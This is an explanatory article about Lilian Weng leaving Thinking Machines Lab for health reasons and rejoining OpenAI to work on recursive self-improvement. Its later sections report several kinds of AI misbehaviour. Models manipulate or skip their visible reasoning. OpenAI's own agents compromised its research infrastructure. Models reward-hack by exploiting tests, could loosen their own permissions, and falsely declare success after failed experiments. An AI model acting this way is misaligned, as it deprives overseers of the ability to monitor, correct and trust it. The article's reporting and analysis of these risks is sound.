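# Lilian Weng's July 2026 departure from Thinking Machines Lab

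## Lilian Weng and the founding of Thinking Machines Lab

Lilian Weng is an artificial intelligence researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2018 to 2024. She then became one of the six cofounders of Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco AI company led by Mira Murati. In late July 2026 Weng resigned, writing that the stress and workload were more than her health could bear. The day after she left, OpenAI confirmed that it was rehiring her. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* (2026) grouped her with AI leaders who had stepped back because of illness, and Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) cited her as an example of founders leaving sooner than they did in the past.

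### Weng's career to 2024

Weng earned undergraduate degrees in computer science and information systems at Peking University and the University of Hong Kong, then a doctorate on complex systems and networks at Indiana University Bloomington, according to *Lilian Weng*, a profile on The Org, which publishes company organization charts. She interned at Facebook, worked at Dropbox as a software engineer and data scientist, and was a machine learning engineer at the lending company Affirm before joining OpenAI in February 2018. By her own account, she came to deep learning fairly late.

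Weng's first project at OpenAI was Dactyl, a humanlike robot hand that the robotics team wanted to solve a Rubik's cube on its own. She looked back on the work in *The power of continuous learning* (2022), an interview on OpenAI's site. The team trained the software that moved the fingers entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. A simulation never quite matches the real world, because the friction is a little off or the cube is too light. So the team varied such properties at random from one run to the next, a technique called domain randomization, until the software could cope with enough variation to work on the real hand. Weng had to learn robotics from the algorithms down to the firmware, the low-level code inside the hardware, according to VOI's *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI*. She stayed with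 the robotics team for two and a half years.

At the start of 2021 she took over Applied AI Research, a team that worked on putting large models to practical use. The work she was proudest of from that period was mostly hands-on safety work. Her team assembled test data to measure how readily a language model produced hateful, sexual or violent text, and built a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to catch unwanted content and identify what was wrong with it. It also worked on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, which drew only women when asked for a nurse and only white people when asked for a professor. Weng and her colleagues designed a process to reduce that bias, with people evaluating the results. In the same interview she named alignment and safety as the most urgent challenges in AI. By alignment she meant making sure that a powerful system does what people want.

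After releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI put Weng in charge of combining its safety work into one team, Safety Systems. According to Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), a Chinese account of her career and exit, the team handled model behavior, safety evaluations, content moderation, the safety infrastructure behind released products, and red-teaming, in which testers attack their own model to find its weak points. The team grew from nothing to more than 80 people and worked on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the voice features and the reasoning model o1. Weng became vice president of research and safety in August 2024.

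She held that post for about three months. In November 2024 she announced on X that her last day would be November 15. AiNews' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes* quotes her as saying in the announcement that she felt "ready to reset and explore something new". She praised the Safety Systems team and did not disclose where she was going. She did not mention any quarrel over safety, management or commercial pressure, and Huxiu concluded that nothing public supports reading this first exit as a protest. That seems fair, although people tend to be polite in farewell notes, so the lack of a complaint is only weak evidence that there was none.

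### Lil'Log

Many researchers know Weng first as the writer of Lil'Log, a blog she began in 2017 as a set of learning notes. She had read so many papers that she could no longer keep them in order, and she believed the best way to learn something was to make sure she could teach it. She did not expect the blog to become popular. In *Welcome to Lil'Log*, Weng jokes that readers can judge from the number of grammar mistakes how much ChatGPT contributes to the writing.

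The posts are long surveys, and many take half an hour or more to read. In each, she gathers the scattered papers on one topic and explains them in order. Her 2023 survey of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, opens with a table of mathematical notation and is about twice as long as the 2020 version it replaced. Another 2023 post, written when AI agents were mostly demonstrations, describes an agent as a language model with planning, memory and the use of outside tools added. Thirteen days after leaving OpenAI, she published a survey of reward hacking, in which some models earn a high score without doing the task, for instance by rewriting the tests meant to check their code. She continued the blog as a cofounder. In a May 2025 post on letting models "think" longer before they answer, she thanks John Schulman, another of the six cofounders, for his edits.

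Surveys like these are useful because researchers publish faster than anyone can read. One sign of the blog's standing is that Purdue University's reading list *Others' Blogs* puts Lil'Log first, ahead of the official blogs of OpenAI and DeepMind. The list gives her job as robotics at OpenAI, so it probably dates from around 2020, before she ran any of the teams that made her a senior figure.

### Murati's new company

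Mira Murati joined OpenAI in 2018 after working at Tesla and the augmented reality firm Leap Motion, and became its chief technology officer in 2022. She resigned in September 2024, two months before Weng, to make time for what she called her own exploration. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, reports that Murati was raising money within a month, though people close to her said she had no clear product in mind. By its account, she focused on hiring and had receptive candidates. "People who like to do research are being forced to do product," a former OpenAI employee said at the time. By January 2025 Murati had recruited her five cofounders, all of whom had worked at OpenAI.

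Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) reported that Murati announced the company on February 18, 2025, with about 30 employees, and gave no details about a first product or funding. About 20 of the 30 came from OpenAI. The table combines job titles from *Thinking Machines*, a page by Lightspeed, one of the investors, with earlier jobs from Contrary Research and eWeek's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders*.

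| Cofounder | Title at the company | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief executive | Chief technology officer of OpenAI |
| John Schulman | Chief scientist | Cofounder of OpenAI, where he helped to design ChatGPT; then a few months at Anthropic |
| Barret Zoph | Chief technology officer | Six years as a research scientist at Google; vice president of research at OpenAI, in charge of post-training (shaping a model's behavior after its first, general training) |
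| Lilian Weng | Cofounder | Vice president of research and safety at OpenAI |
| Andrew Tulloch | Cofounder | Meta; senior technical staff at OpenAI |
| Luke Metz | Cofounder | Senior technical staff at OpenAI |

Zoph, Tulloch and Metz all left before Weng. Like Tulloch and Metz, she had no title other than cofounder, and the company never published a detailed division of duties, so it is not clear which team or product she led.

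When Weng resigned, she said she had been at the company for 20 months. Her last day, July 28, 2026, came only 17 months after the launch, but work had begun well before Murati publicly named the project. The Org dates Weng's role from January 2025, about 18 months before she left. Her last day at OpenAI was November 15, 2024, 20 months and about two weeks before her departure, so she probably joined Murati's project more or less directly and counted from then.

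### What the company set out to do

*Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) notes that the company is a public benefit corporation. Like an ordinary business, it has shareholders who hope for a return, but its charter also names a public purpose, which the directors have to weigh against the shareholders' profit. The directors largely decide how much profit to give up for that purpose, so outsiders can infer little about how the company will behave from its legal form alone.

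Thinking Machines Lab says on its website that it aims to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It says that people find current systems hard to adapt to their own needs, and that knowledge of how to train them is concentrated in a few leading laboratories. It promises to publish papers and code, and to build systems that work with people "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". Axios contrasted this with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, two other companies founded by people from OpenAI, which it described as more single-minded about AI that surpasses humans. The contrast is limited, because Thinking Machines Lab also commits on its website to building models at the frontier of capability.

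A developer can let people customize a language model by letting them download it. A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests and get answers back. With an open-weight model, anybody can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it, usually by training it a little further on their own data (fine-tuning). Sacra, another firm that researches private companies, says that releasing the weights gives developers more choice about where to run a model. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", which in its strict sense also covers the training code and enough information about the data for others to rebuild the system.

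In February 2025 the company promised to be open in its work but did not commit to open models. On July 15, 2026, less than two weeks before Weng left, it released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch, with open weights. Releasing open weights is in slight tension with the company's promise to prevent misuse of the models it releases. A developer can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers and cut off those who abuse it, but it cannot do either once someone has downloaded a copy.

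### Seed rounds, valuations and vesting

New companies of this sort rely for years on money from investors, which they raise in rounds. The seed round is the first large one, and it often comes before the company has anything to sell. Investors pay the company cash for newly issued shares, so the two sides have to agree on what the company is worth. Its value before the investment is the pre-money valuation, and adding the new cash gives the post-money valuation.

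Suppose a company's founders hold all 8 million of its shares, and an investor agrees to a pre-money valuation of $8 million. Each share is then worth $1, so the investor puts in $2 million and gets 2 million new shares. The company now has 10 million shares and a post-money valuation of $10 million, and the investor owns 20% of it. A cofounder with 1 million shares has gone from owning 12.5% of the company to 10%, although the stake is still worth $1 million on paper.

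Pre-money and post-money valuations are easy to confuse, but sometimes reports disagree even on the same measure. Axios reported that Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025 at a pre-money valuation of $8 billion, which comes to $10 billion post-money, while Contrary Research gives about $12 billion post-money.

Founders and early staff usually have to earn their shares over time, through a process called vesting. A common schedule runs for four years with a one-year cliff, meaning that nothing vests until the first year is over. An engineer granted 48,000 shares on this schedule would get none if she left after 11 months. At 12 months, 12,000 would vest at once, followed by 1,000 each month, so if she left after 18 months she would keep 18,000 and give up 30,000. Vesting is meant to make leaving expensive, but it works less well when a rival can pay more in cash than the unvested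 shares seem likely to be worth. Fortune (2026) reported that young AI labs, which can offer equity that might one day be worth billions, were struggling to compete with the cash packages at Meta, Google and OpenAI.

### What a cofounder is responsible for

A cofounder is someone who helped start a company. The title is not a legal office and carries no fixed duties. In practice, a cofounder tends to be responsible for whatever the company needs. Huxiu lists hiring, fundraising, strategy, company culture and the expectations of outsiders, on top of research and product. The limits of the job are usually much harder to identify than those of an employed researcher's, because a cofounder is partly responsible for a missed deadline or failed hire anywhere in the company.

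Cofounders normally hold a large block of shares, and at Thinking Machines Lab the founding shareholders' votes count 100 times as much as other shareholders' votes. The other five cofounders shared responsibility for the whole company, but Murati has the deciding vote on the board.

Weng wrote on X in July 2026 that being a cofounder was fun because it "forced" her to think in new ways about company strategy and team building. In the same post, she said she was driven by curiosity and happiest working on poorly defined problems. She had already led a team at OpenAI, Safety Systems, but other people there were responsible for keeping the company funded.

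## What Weng said when she resigned

Weng announced her resignation on X on Monday, July 27, 2026, by sharing a farewell note to her colleagues. "It is a hard and sad decision," she wrote in the post, adding that she had already sent the message to "folks at Thinky", using a nickname for the company. The post drew about 9,000 likes and 2.1 million views. Journalists in several countries paraphrased the note, some in considerably stronger language than hers.

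### The farewell note

Weng had missed part of the run-up to the company's first model, and she apologized repeatedly in her resignation note. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 covered the note within hours in *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026), reporting that "sorry" and "letting you down" come up several times. Weng also wrote that her 20 months at the company felt like a lifetime, and she praised the newly released Inkling as a remarkable milestone in the company's history.

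Weng said she was leaving because of her health. She said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than in any other period of her life. After months of thinking it over, she had to admit that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically", according to The Next Web, which quoted Business Insider's report. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), another summary of that report, says she told colleagues that she no longer felt able to keep up the pace a startup demands.

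Weng named no illness or diagnosis. Accounts differ slightly on what she said about the seven months. Some mention only how often she was ill, while Huxiu and Ramesh both report that she had also been more severely ill than before. Since those two agree, her note probably mentioned both frequency and severity. In either version she was comparing her health with her own past, so we can't tell from it how ill she was.

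Weng tried to rest and take ordinary sick leave while the company was rushing to finish Inkling, but she felt guilty about stopping while everyone else kept working. She wrote that resting while fighting off guilt did not feel good. None of the accounts describes anyone at the company refusing her leave or pressing her to come back.

She also considered staying on in a narrower role, with less stress and uncertainty, but decided that it wouldn't suit her. She would feel she wasn't doing the job properly if she couldn't put all her energy into something she was responsible for. Weng did not spell out why she still wanted a smaller role at another company. The reason may be that a cofounder who cuts back still knows what is going wrong in the rest of the company and which colleagues are covering for her, so a narrower role at Thinking Machines Lab could easily have felt like a large job half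 done. She would presumably take the same standards to a new employer, but there she could do all of a smaller job without having given up a larger one at the same company.

She was staying in the field, and wrote that she still loved AI and enjoyed reading research papers. She wanted her next job to be "more predictable" and "scoped", meaning clearly limited, and she did not want to be a cofounder again. Such a job could still involve long hours, but she wanted to escape the constant pressure and uncertainty of the cofounder's role. In the published accounts of her note, she does not say where she was going.

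Weng also did not complain about the company. 爱范儿 points out that she did not discuss its valuation, its fundraising or the other people who had left. The seven months she described began around the turn of the year, but she did not connect them to the departures of two other cofounders in January 2026.

Weng's silence may not mean much, because she probably still owned shares in the company, which would give her a financial as well as a personal reason to leave on good terms. But someone hiding a quarrel could write a short, vague note, like the one Weng wrote when she left OpenAI in 2024. This time she described months of illness, her guilt about sick leave and a compromise she had considered and rejected. It seems more likely than not that she gave her main reason, though she may have had others.

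### What the press added

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) gave the shortest summary and one of the more accurate. It reported that being a cofounder was taking a toll on Weng's health and that she wanted a more focused position. This combines her separate remarks about her workload and the kind of job she wanted next, but adds little to them.

The Next Web went further, with a headline saying that Weng "left the AI race". She had not said this, and it contradicts her wish to stay in AI. The article opens by saying that she stepped down because the job was making her ill. She wrote something close to this, that the stress and workload were more than her health could sustain, but in the passages that reporters quoted she did not say what had caused the illness. The article's description of her as "burned-out talent" is the writer's own.

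Ramesh's account is the most embellished. Ramesh turns Weng's reported remark that resting with a guilty conscience did not feel good into "agonizing guilt", and writes that the company's pace "had pushed her body to its absolute limits". Ramesh also writes that Weng made her decision when she realized that human stamina cannot scale without limit as software models do. No other account attributes this thought to her. 爱范儿 had used almost the same comparison two days earlier, as a heading above its own writer's reflections on the AI industry. Ramesh may have taken it from there or thought of it independently, since it is fairly obvious, but there is no good reason to attribute it to Weng.

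Weng wrote about her own health and her own job. Business Insider, according to IT之家's summary, presented her resignation as a sign that the AI industry may now be harming the health of the people who build AI. That may be true, but a claim about the industry needs evidence from more than one person.

### When she resigned and when she left

Reports differ by about a day on when Weng announced her resignation and when OpenAI confirmed her return. Her post on X is dated Monday, July 27. Ramesh and Huxiu both link to it, and the identification number in the link, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to noon that day in San Francisco. The Next Web reports that she announced her decision on Tuesday and that OpenAI confirmed her return on Wednesday, but its headline puts two days between the events, which fits a Monday announcement better.

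According to 爱范儿, Weng wrote in her note that "tomorrow" would be her last day. She posted it on Monday in California, so she meant Tuesday, July 28. Huxiu gives the same date. Some other accounts give July 29, probably because of the time difference. 爱范儿 published its article shortly after noon on Tuesday in Beijing, when it was still Monday evening in San Francisco, so a reader in China would naturally have taken "tomorrow" to mean Wednesday.

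Weng announced her resignation on Monday, July 27, and worked her last day on Tuesday, July 28. OpenAI confirmed on Wednesday, July 29, that it was rehiring her. Writers put either 24 hours or two days between her exit and her return, depending on whether they count from her last day or her announcement.

### "The future worth building is human"

Weng ended the note with "The future worth building is human" and repeated the line in her post. Taken alone, it sounds like a comment on her own situation. Huxiu translated it into Chinese to mean that the future should put people first, and remarked that Weng was now the first person it applied to.

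Her colleagues would have recognized the line as the title of Thinking Machines' mission essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. According to Noqta's *Thinking Machines Manifesto* (2026), the company published the essay on July 10, 17 days before Weng resigned. She may well have intended both meanings. But people who leave over a company's direction don't usually sign off with its mission statement, so the line is some evidence that she still agreed with the company's aims.

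The essay is mainly about who should shape AI. Thinking Machines starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among the people doing the work, changes all the time and is often impossible to write down. The company's examples are a chef working out a new recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging the shelves. It argues that an AI model trained in one place and then frozen has the same problem, however intelligent it is. It treats chess and mathematics as exceptions because the goal is fixed and no relevant knowledge is hidden. In other areas, the company concludes, organizations should be able to train models on their own knowledge and keep adapting them as that knowledge changes.

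It then argues that keeping people involved is a technical problem. Users currently type to a model in a small text box and then wait, which makes it hard to correct the model while it works. The company is therefore building models that handle live conversation, including interruptions and gestures. It also objects to the usual measure of progress, the length of the software tasks an AI can complete alone, because this doesn't measure what people and machines can achieve together.

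The last part of the argument is about values. If a handful of companies decide how AI behaves, anyone who gains control of those companies also controls the values. Users can give a model written instructions, but the company thinks these change only its surface behavior. A model whose core behavior changed with instructions would be unsafe, since attackers could write instructions too. So the company wants users to be able to alter the model's weights, and it imagines many AIs with different values competing with and learning from one another. It calls this "decentralized alignment".

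The argument from Hayek is weaker than it first appears, because a general model can read a firm's records when it needs them, without being retrained. The company would presumably reply that the most valuable know-how is not in the records, but then it is hard to see how all of it would get into the training data. Retraining probably has some advantage, since examples of a chef's past decisions might convey some skill that the chef could never put into instructions. The size of that advantage depends on the task, and the company's essay gives no measurements.

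A more serious problem with the argument about values is that a user who can change a model's values can also remove its safeguards. The company concedes this, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann on how closely the useful and harmful sides of technology are connected. It promises research on safer models that users still own, but doesn't explain how that would work. It also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, and acknowledges that it benefits when customers use what sets them apart.

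In the essay, the company complains about AI that is "trained in a handful of places and then frozen." It names no rival, but the complaint plainly covers the large laboratories, including OpenAI, where Weng was about to return.

### Replies from colleagues

Murati's public reply was warm. "We'll miss you," she wrote, and "I'm glad that you're putting your health first." She thanked Weng for everything she had done and said that building the company together had been precious. Huxiu found no hint of a disagreement in the reply. Murati's public account of Zoph's exit in January had been far harsher, so her warmth toward Weng probably reflects more than good manners.

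Soumith Chintala, a core developer of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, also sent good wishes, as did Saurabh Garg and a number of former colleagues and other researchers. Most told her that her health mattered more and that she should get a good rest. According to IT之家's summary, Business Insider took the response as proof that Weng was not the only person suffering under the pressure of the AI race. The replies are poor evidence for that, because people send kind messages to an ill colleague whether or not they are under strain themselves.

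Weng wrote that she wanted a different kind of job, but many people who replied on the first day seem to have assumed that she was about to take time off. 爱范儿's writer seems to have assumed the same, and ended by saying that the important thing now was for her to allow herself to stop.

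## Her return to OpenAI the next day

On Wednesday, July 29, 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Weng was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. OpenAI then confirmed the hire to TechCrunch and Business Insider. The Chinese financial site 中财网 carried OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI重聘AI安全专家加速递归自我改进研究* (2026) at 6:11 a.m. on Thursday, when it was still Wednesday afternoon in San Francisco. Two other Thinking Machines cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, had already returned to OpenAI.

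Companies rarely fill a senior research post overnight, so Weng had probably been talking to OpenAI before she resigned. When she wrote that she wanted a "scoped" job, she may have been describing an offer she already had. Neither Weng nor OpenAI has confirmed this.

### What OpenAI confirmed

According to Huxiu, OpenAI said Weng would lead a senior team devoted to its internal research, supporting work across the research organization that includes recursive self-improvement. 中财网 reports that the team exists to speed up OpenAI's research, with a particular focus on recursive self-improvement. The Next Web mentions only recursive self-improvement. It is therefore unclear whether recursive self-improvement is most of Weng's job or one part of it, which matters for judging how "scoped" the job is.

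As of early December 2026, neither Weng nor OpenAI appears to have disclosed her title, start date, team size or manager. Huxiu noted at the time that her hours, management duties and any arrangements for her health were also unknown. In September, OpenAI published a long account of how it uses AI in its own research, but did not mention her. Outsiders also don't know whether her new job includes safety, her main field when she last worked there.

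Huxiu suggests that OpenAI wanted Weng because she had built a team there from scratch and knew how the company tests and releases its models. In its view, OpenAI had been using scattered AI tools and experiments to speed up research, and now wanted someone to turn these into a coordinated program. That is a guess, but it is consistent with a team that supports the whole research organization.

### How recursive self-improvement is supposed to work

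The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the current term back to this argument.

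In a lab today, the process would begin with researchers using their current model to help build the next one. The model writes training code, prepares data, runs experiments, monitors training for faults and helps evaluate the result. This help lets the lab finish the second model sooner or make it better. The researchers then use the second model to help build a third. If the second model is better at AI research than the first, the third should take even less human effort, and so on.

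Suppose that people working alone need 12 months to build a new model, and that AI help cuts this to eight. If later models are no more helpful than the first, the laboratory will produce new models at a steady pace, one every eight months. Suppose instead that each model cuts the time needed for the next one by a third. The models then take 12 months, 8, a little over 5, about 3.6 and so on, and the total never exceeds 36 months however many models there are. This is the arithmetic behind the intelligence explosion. No laboratory could train a new model in an afternoon, so something would have to slow the process down. People disagree about what that would be and how soon it would matter.

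The work that AI doesn't speed up is likely to slow progress. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64% as long as before. Instant coding would only cut this to 60%. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also expects computing power to limit progress.

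### Why the work is contested

Researchers disagree about whether the process has become recursive. Salvaggio describes a report on Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't settle the question, because we would see a single doubling of speed at first in both of the cases above.

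*递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an explainer hosted by Huxiu (虎嗅网), makes the same distinction. Its author, Zhao Zhimin, accepts that some AI systems can now improve themselves within limits that people set, but finds no public evidence that an improved system is better than its predecessor at making the next improvement. OpenAI measures the relevant abilities with an internal "RSI Index", on which GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57.9%. Zhao warns against taking the second score to mean that OpenAI is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement, because the company has not published the full set of questions or how it weights them.

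*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, March 2026) argued that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a "fast takeoff", a sudden, runaway rise in ability. Lambert still expected at least a year of rapid progress. By November, METR's researchers were having trouble keeping up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The disagreement over a fast takeoff may therefore become harder to settle at the time when it matters most.

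The other dispute is about safety. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement (RSI) because work on keeping AI aligned with human intentions may not speed up as much as everything else. OpenAI admits that it does not "yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company was losing one of its main ways to catch misbehavior, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Newer models can manipulate this reasoning, and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

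Pachocki still sees a case for training much smarter models quickly, because people will need them to build defenses against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, but it isn't quite, since a company might need defenses against AI that somebody else has built. Every leading laboratory can use the same argument to justify its own speed, though, which is presumably one reason Pachocki also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

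### Weng's post on harnesses

Just over three weeks before she resigned, Weng published *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of part of this subject, on Lil'Log. A harness is the software around a model, including the tools the model can use, the files that serve as its memory and the workflow that takes it from planning to checking the result. Coding products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have harnesses.

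Weng expects recursive self-improvement to begin with AI improving its harness rather than a model rewriting its own weights. Improving the harness is easier because it is ordinary code. A better harness lets AI do more of the research, which produces smarter models that can work with simpler harnesses. When she announced the post on X on July 7, Weng added that models may eventually absorb many of these improvements, but that the need to specify goals and context will remain.

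One of her examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a simple harness. The agent reads the log of its performance on a set of programming tasks, looks for what went wrong and edits its harness code to produce a new version of itself. The system tests the new agent and keeps it if it does well enough. It then picks the next parent from the growing pool, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% without any change to the language model.

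This is fairly close to recursion, because the agent is improving itself. But all the gains come from making better use of the same model, so they presumably run out at some point. Weng also describes a 2023 experiment in which Zelikman and colleagues had language models repeatedly rewrite a program for improving other programs. The results got better over successive rounds with GPT-4, but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Weng concludes that a recursive setup is not enough without a capable model.

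Much of the post is about what could go wrong. These methods work best when a computer can score the results quickly, and nobody has a quick test for whether a research question is worth asking. Weng cites Trehan and Chopra, who tried to have language models turn research ideas into finished papers. Human experts selected four ideas, and the models completed only one. One recurring problem was that the models declared success after noisy or failed experiments.

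She also returns to reward hacking, the subject of her 2024 survey. A system that can edit its own harness might raise its score by exploiting the tests, or loosen the restrictions on what it may do. Weng therefore wants the tests and permissions kept where the system cannot change them, and wants people to stay involved by reviewing the important decisions.

Huxiu rightly cautions that posts on Lil'Log, Weng's personal blog, do not show what she worked on at Thinking Machines Lab. But the post does show that she was interested in recursive self-improvement before OpenAI announced her new job, so the subject may have attracted her, whatever she thought of the pace.

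### OpenAI's targets and figures

Weng was joining a program with public deadlines. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the company a goal of building an AI that could help with research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a stronger automated researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal by its own measurements. OpenAI had confirmed Weng's hire less than six weeks earlier, so she can't have contributed much to that result.

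OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn says the automated researcher planned for 2028 could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. The step from one to the other is much larger than the names suggest. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced.

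OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had done fewer hours of work than the humans. eWeek points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day to the total.

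The agents' success rate is a better measure. In a follow-up published on November 18, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents working unaided had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a trained model).

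OpenAI has a "research intern" that can do some tasks lasting days, but the definition of an intern allows for human direction, and OpenAI's agents often need it. Left alone, they fail at more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. In the six months before the September account, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The improvement would look larger than it was if they had learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and smaller if they had become more ambitious. OpenAI's headline figure is close to the measure that Thinking Machines rejected in its mission essay, though OpenAI also reports how often people have to help.

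### Does the new job contradict her reasons?

The Next Web saw an irony in the move. "Weng wanted a slower lane," it concluded. "She got the fastest problem in the field." It allowed for a kinder interpretation, in which Weng chose her health and her former employer welcomed her back, but suggested that the AI race can pull even exhausted people straight back.

Huxiu explained the apparent contradiction by saying that Weng wanted to keep working in AI without a cofounder's duties. At OpenAI she would have a relatively clear research task, while other people worried about the company's funding and strategy. Huxiu added that nobody could say for certain that the new job would be easier. According to Huxiu, TechCrunch similarly found that the choice looked contradictory but might involve less direct startup pressure. Axios's observation that AI founders are often researchers at heart, not entrepreneurs,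 also supports this explanation.

The Next Web conflates the speed of a field with the strain of a particular job. A nurse on fixed shifts in an emergency ward deals with urgent problems all day but can hand them over when the shift ends, while the owner of a quiet clinic may lie awake worrying about payroll. Weng asked for predictable work with clear limits, not a slow or unimportant subject.

The Next Web also writes that she was "back at OpenAI" on Wednesday. OpenAI had confirmed that she was rejoining, but that doesn't establish when she started work. The supposed contradiction mostly disappears if she took three months off first, but it is harder to explain if she started the following Monday, given what she had just written about her health.

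Huxiu's reply also has a weakness, because a senior team that supports research across OpenAI may have to answer to many teams with their own deadlines, which is not obviously a clear and limited task. The timing was also poor for anyone who wanted predictability. On July 20, nine days before it confirmed the hire, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. When it restored the service, it added restrictions that forced research teams to change how they worked.

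On the public evidence, the move fits Weng's note, since she gave up being a cofounder, stayed in AI and took a research job. It is much less clear that she got the predictable, limited job she wanted. If she started after a long break and leads a small team with a defined project, Huxiu's reply is right. If she went straight to work and is personally responsible for coordinating research across the company to meet the March 2028 deadline, The Next Web has the better argument, even though she is no longer a cofounder. Weng's own account after a year in the job would be better evidence than these details, because a job that looks limited on paper can still be exhausting.

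## The three cofounders who left before Weng

Weng was the fourth of the six cofounders to leave Thinking Machines Lab and the third to go from there to OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left for OpenAI in the same week of January 2026. None of the three publicly gave health as a reason for leaving. By September 2026, all three had left those jobs too.

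### Andrew Tulloch and Meta

Tulloch spent 11 years at Meta before he went to OpenAI in 2023 and then helped Murati start Thinking Machines Lab. In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company and, when that failed, approached Tulloch about returning, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*.

Hiring individual researchers is a natural second choice for a buyer that can't acquire the whole company. A young AI company owns little besides its research and the shares that keep its researchers there, so a rival can get much of what it wanted by hiring the best researchers. The company's investors get nothing when that happens. Very large pay offers also look less strange when the alternative was to buy the entire company.

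The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's offer to Tulloch could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, about an eighth of investors' $12 billion valuation of Thinking Machines Lab. Meta called the figure "ridiculous", but both accounts could be honest because $1.5 billion was a ceiling. 杨 (2026) explains in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, a Chinese summary of the Journal's later reporting, that the total assumed top bonuses and an excellent run for Meta's shares. For example, shares worth $500 million today would be worth $1.5 billion if their price tripled.

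Tulloch turned the offer down. He may have had financial reasons as well as loyalty. By late 2025, Murati was discussing a valuation of about $50 billion with investors, and at that valuation a 3% stake would also be worth $1.5 billion. The size of Tulloch's stake is not public.

A few months later he went to Meta anyway. Hagey and Bobrowsky (2025) reported in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder departs for Meta* that he told colleagues on October 10, 2025, and that the company confirmed it the next day. A spokeswoman said he had decided to pursue "a different path for personal reasons". Some later accounts put the move in November, which may be when he started work.

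We can't learn much from that statement. It came from the company, which did not want to tell other staff that Meta had outbid it, and "personal reasons" can cover anything from a family matter to money. We also don't know what changed between the refusal and the move. Meta did not disclose what it eventually paid him, and the $1.5 billion figure refers to the offer he refused. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, calls him one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry, which may well be right, but no published figure confirms it.

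If the company applied the common one-year cliff to its founders, Tulloch lost all his shares when he left in October, because he had been a cofounder only since the start of the year. But founders often negotiate their own terms, so he may have kept some.

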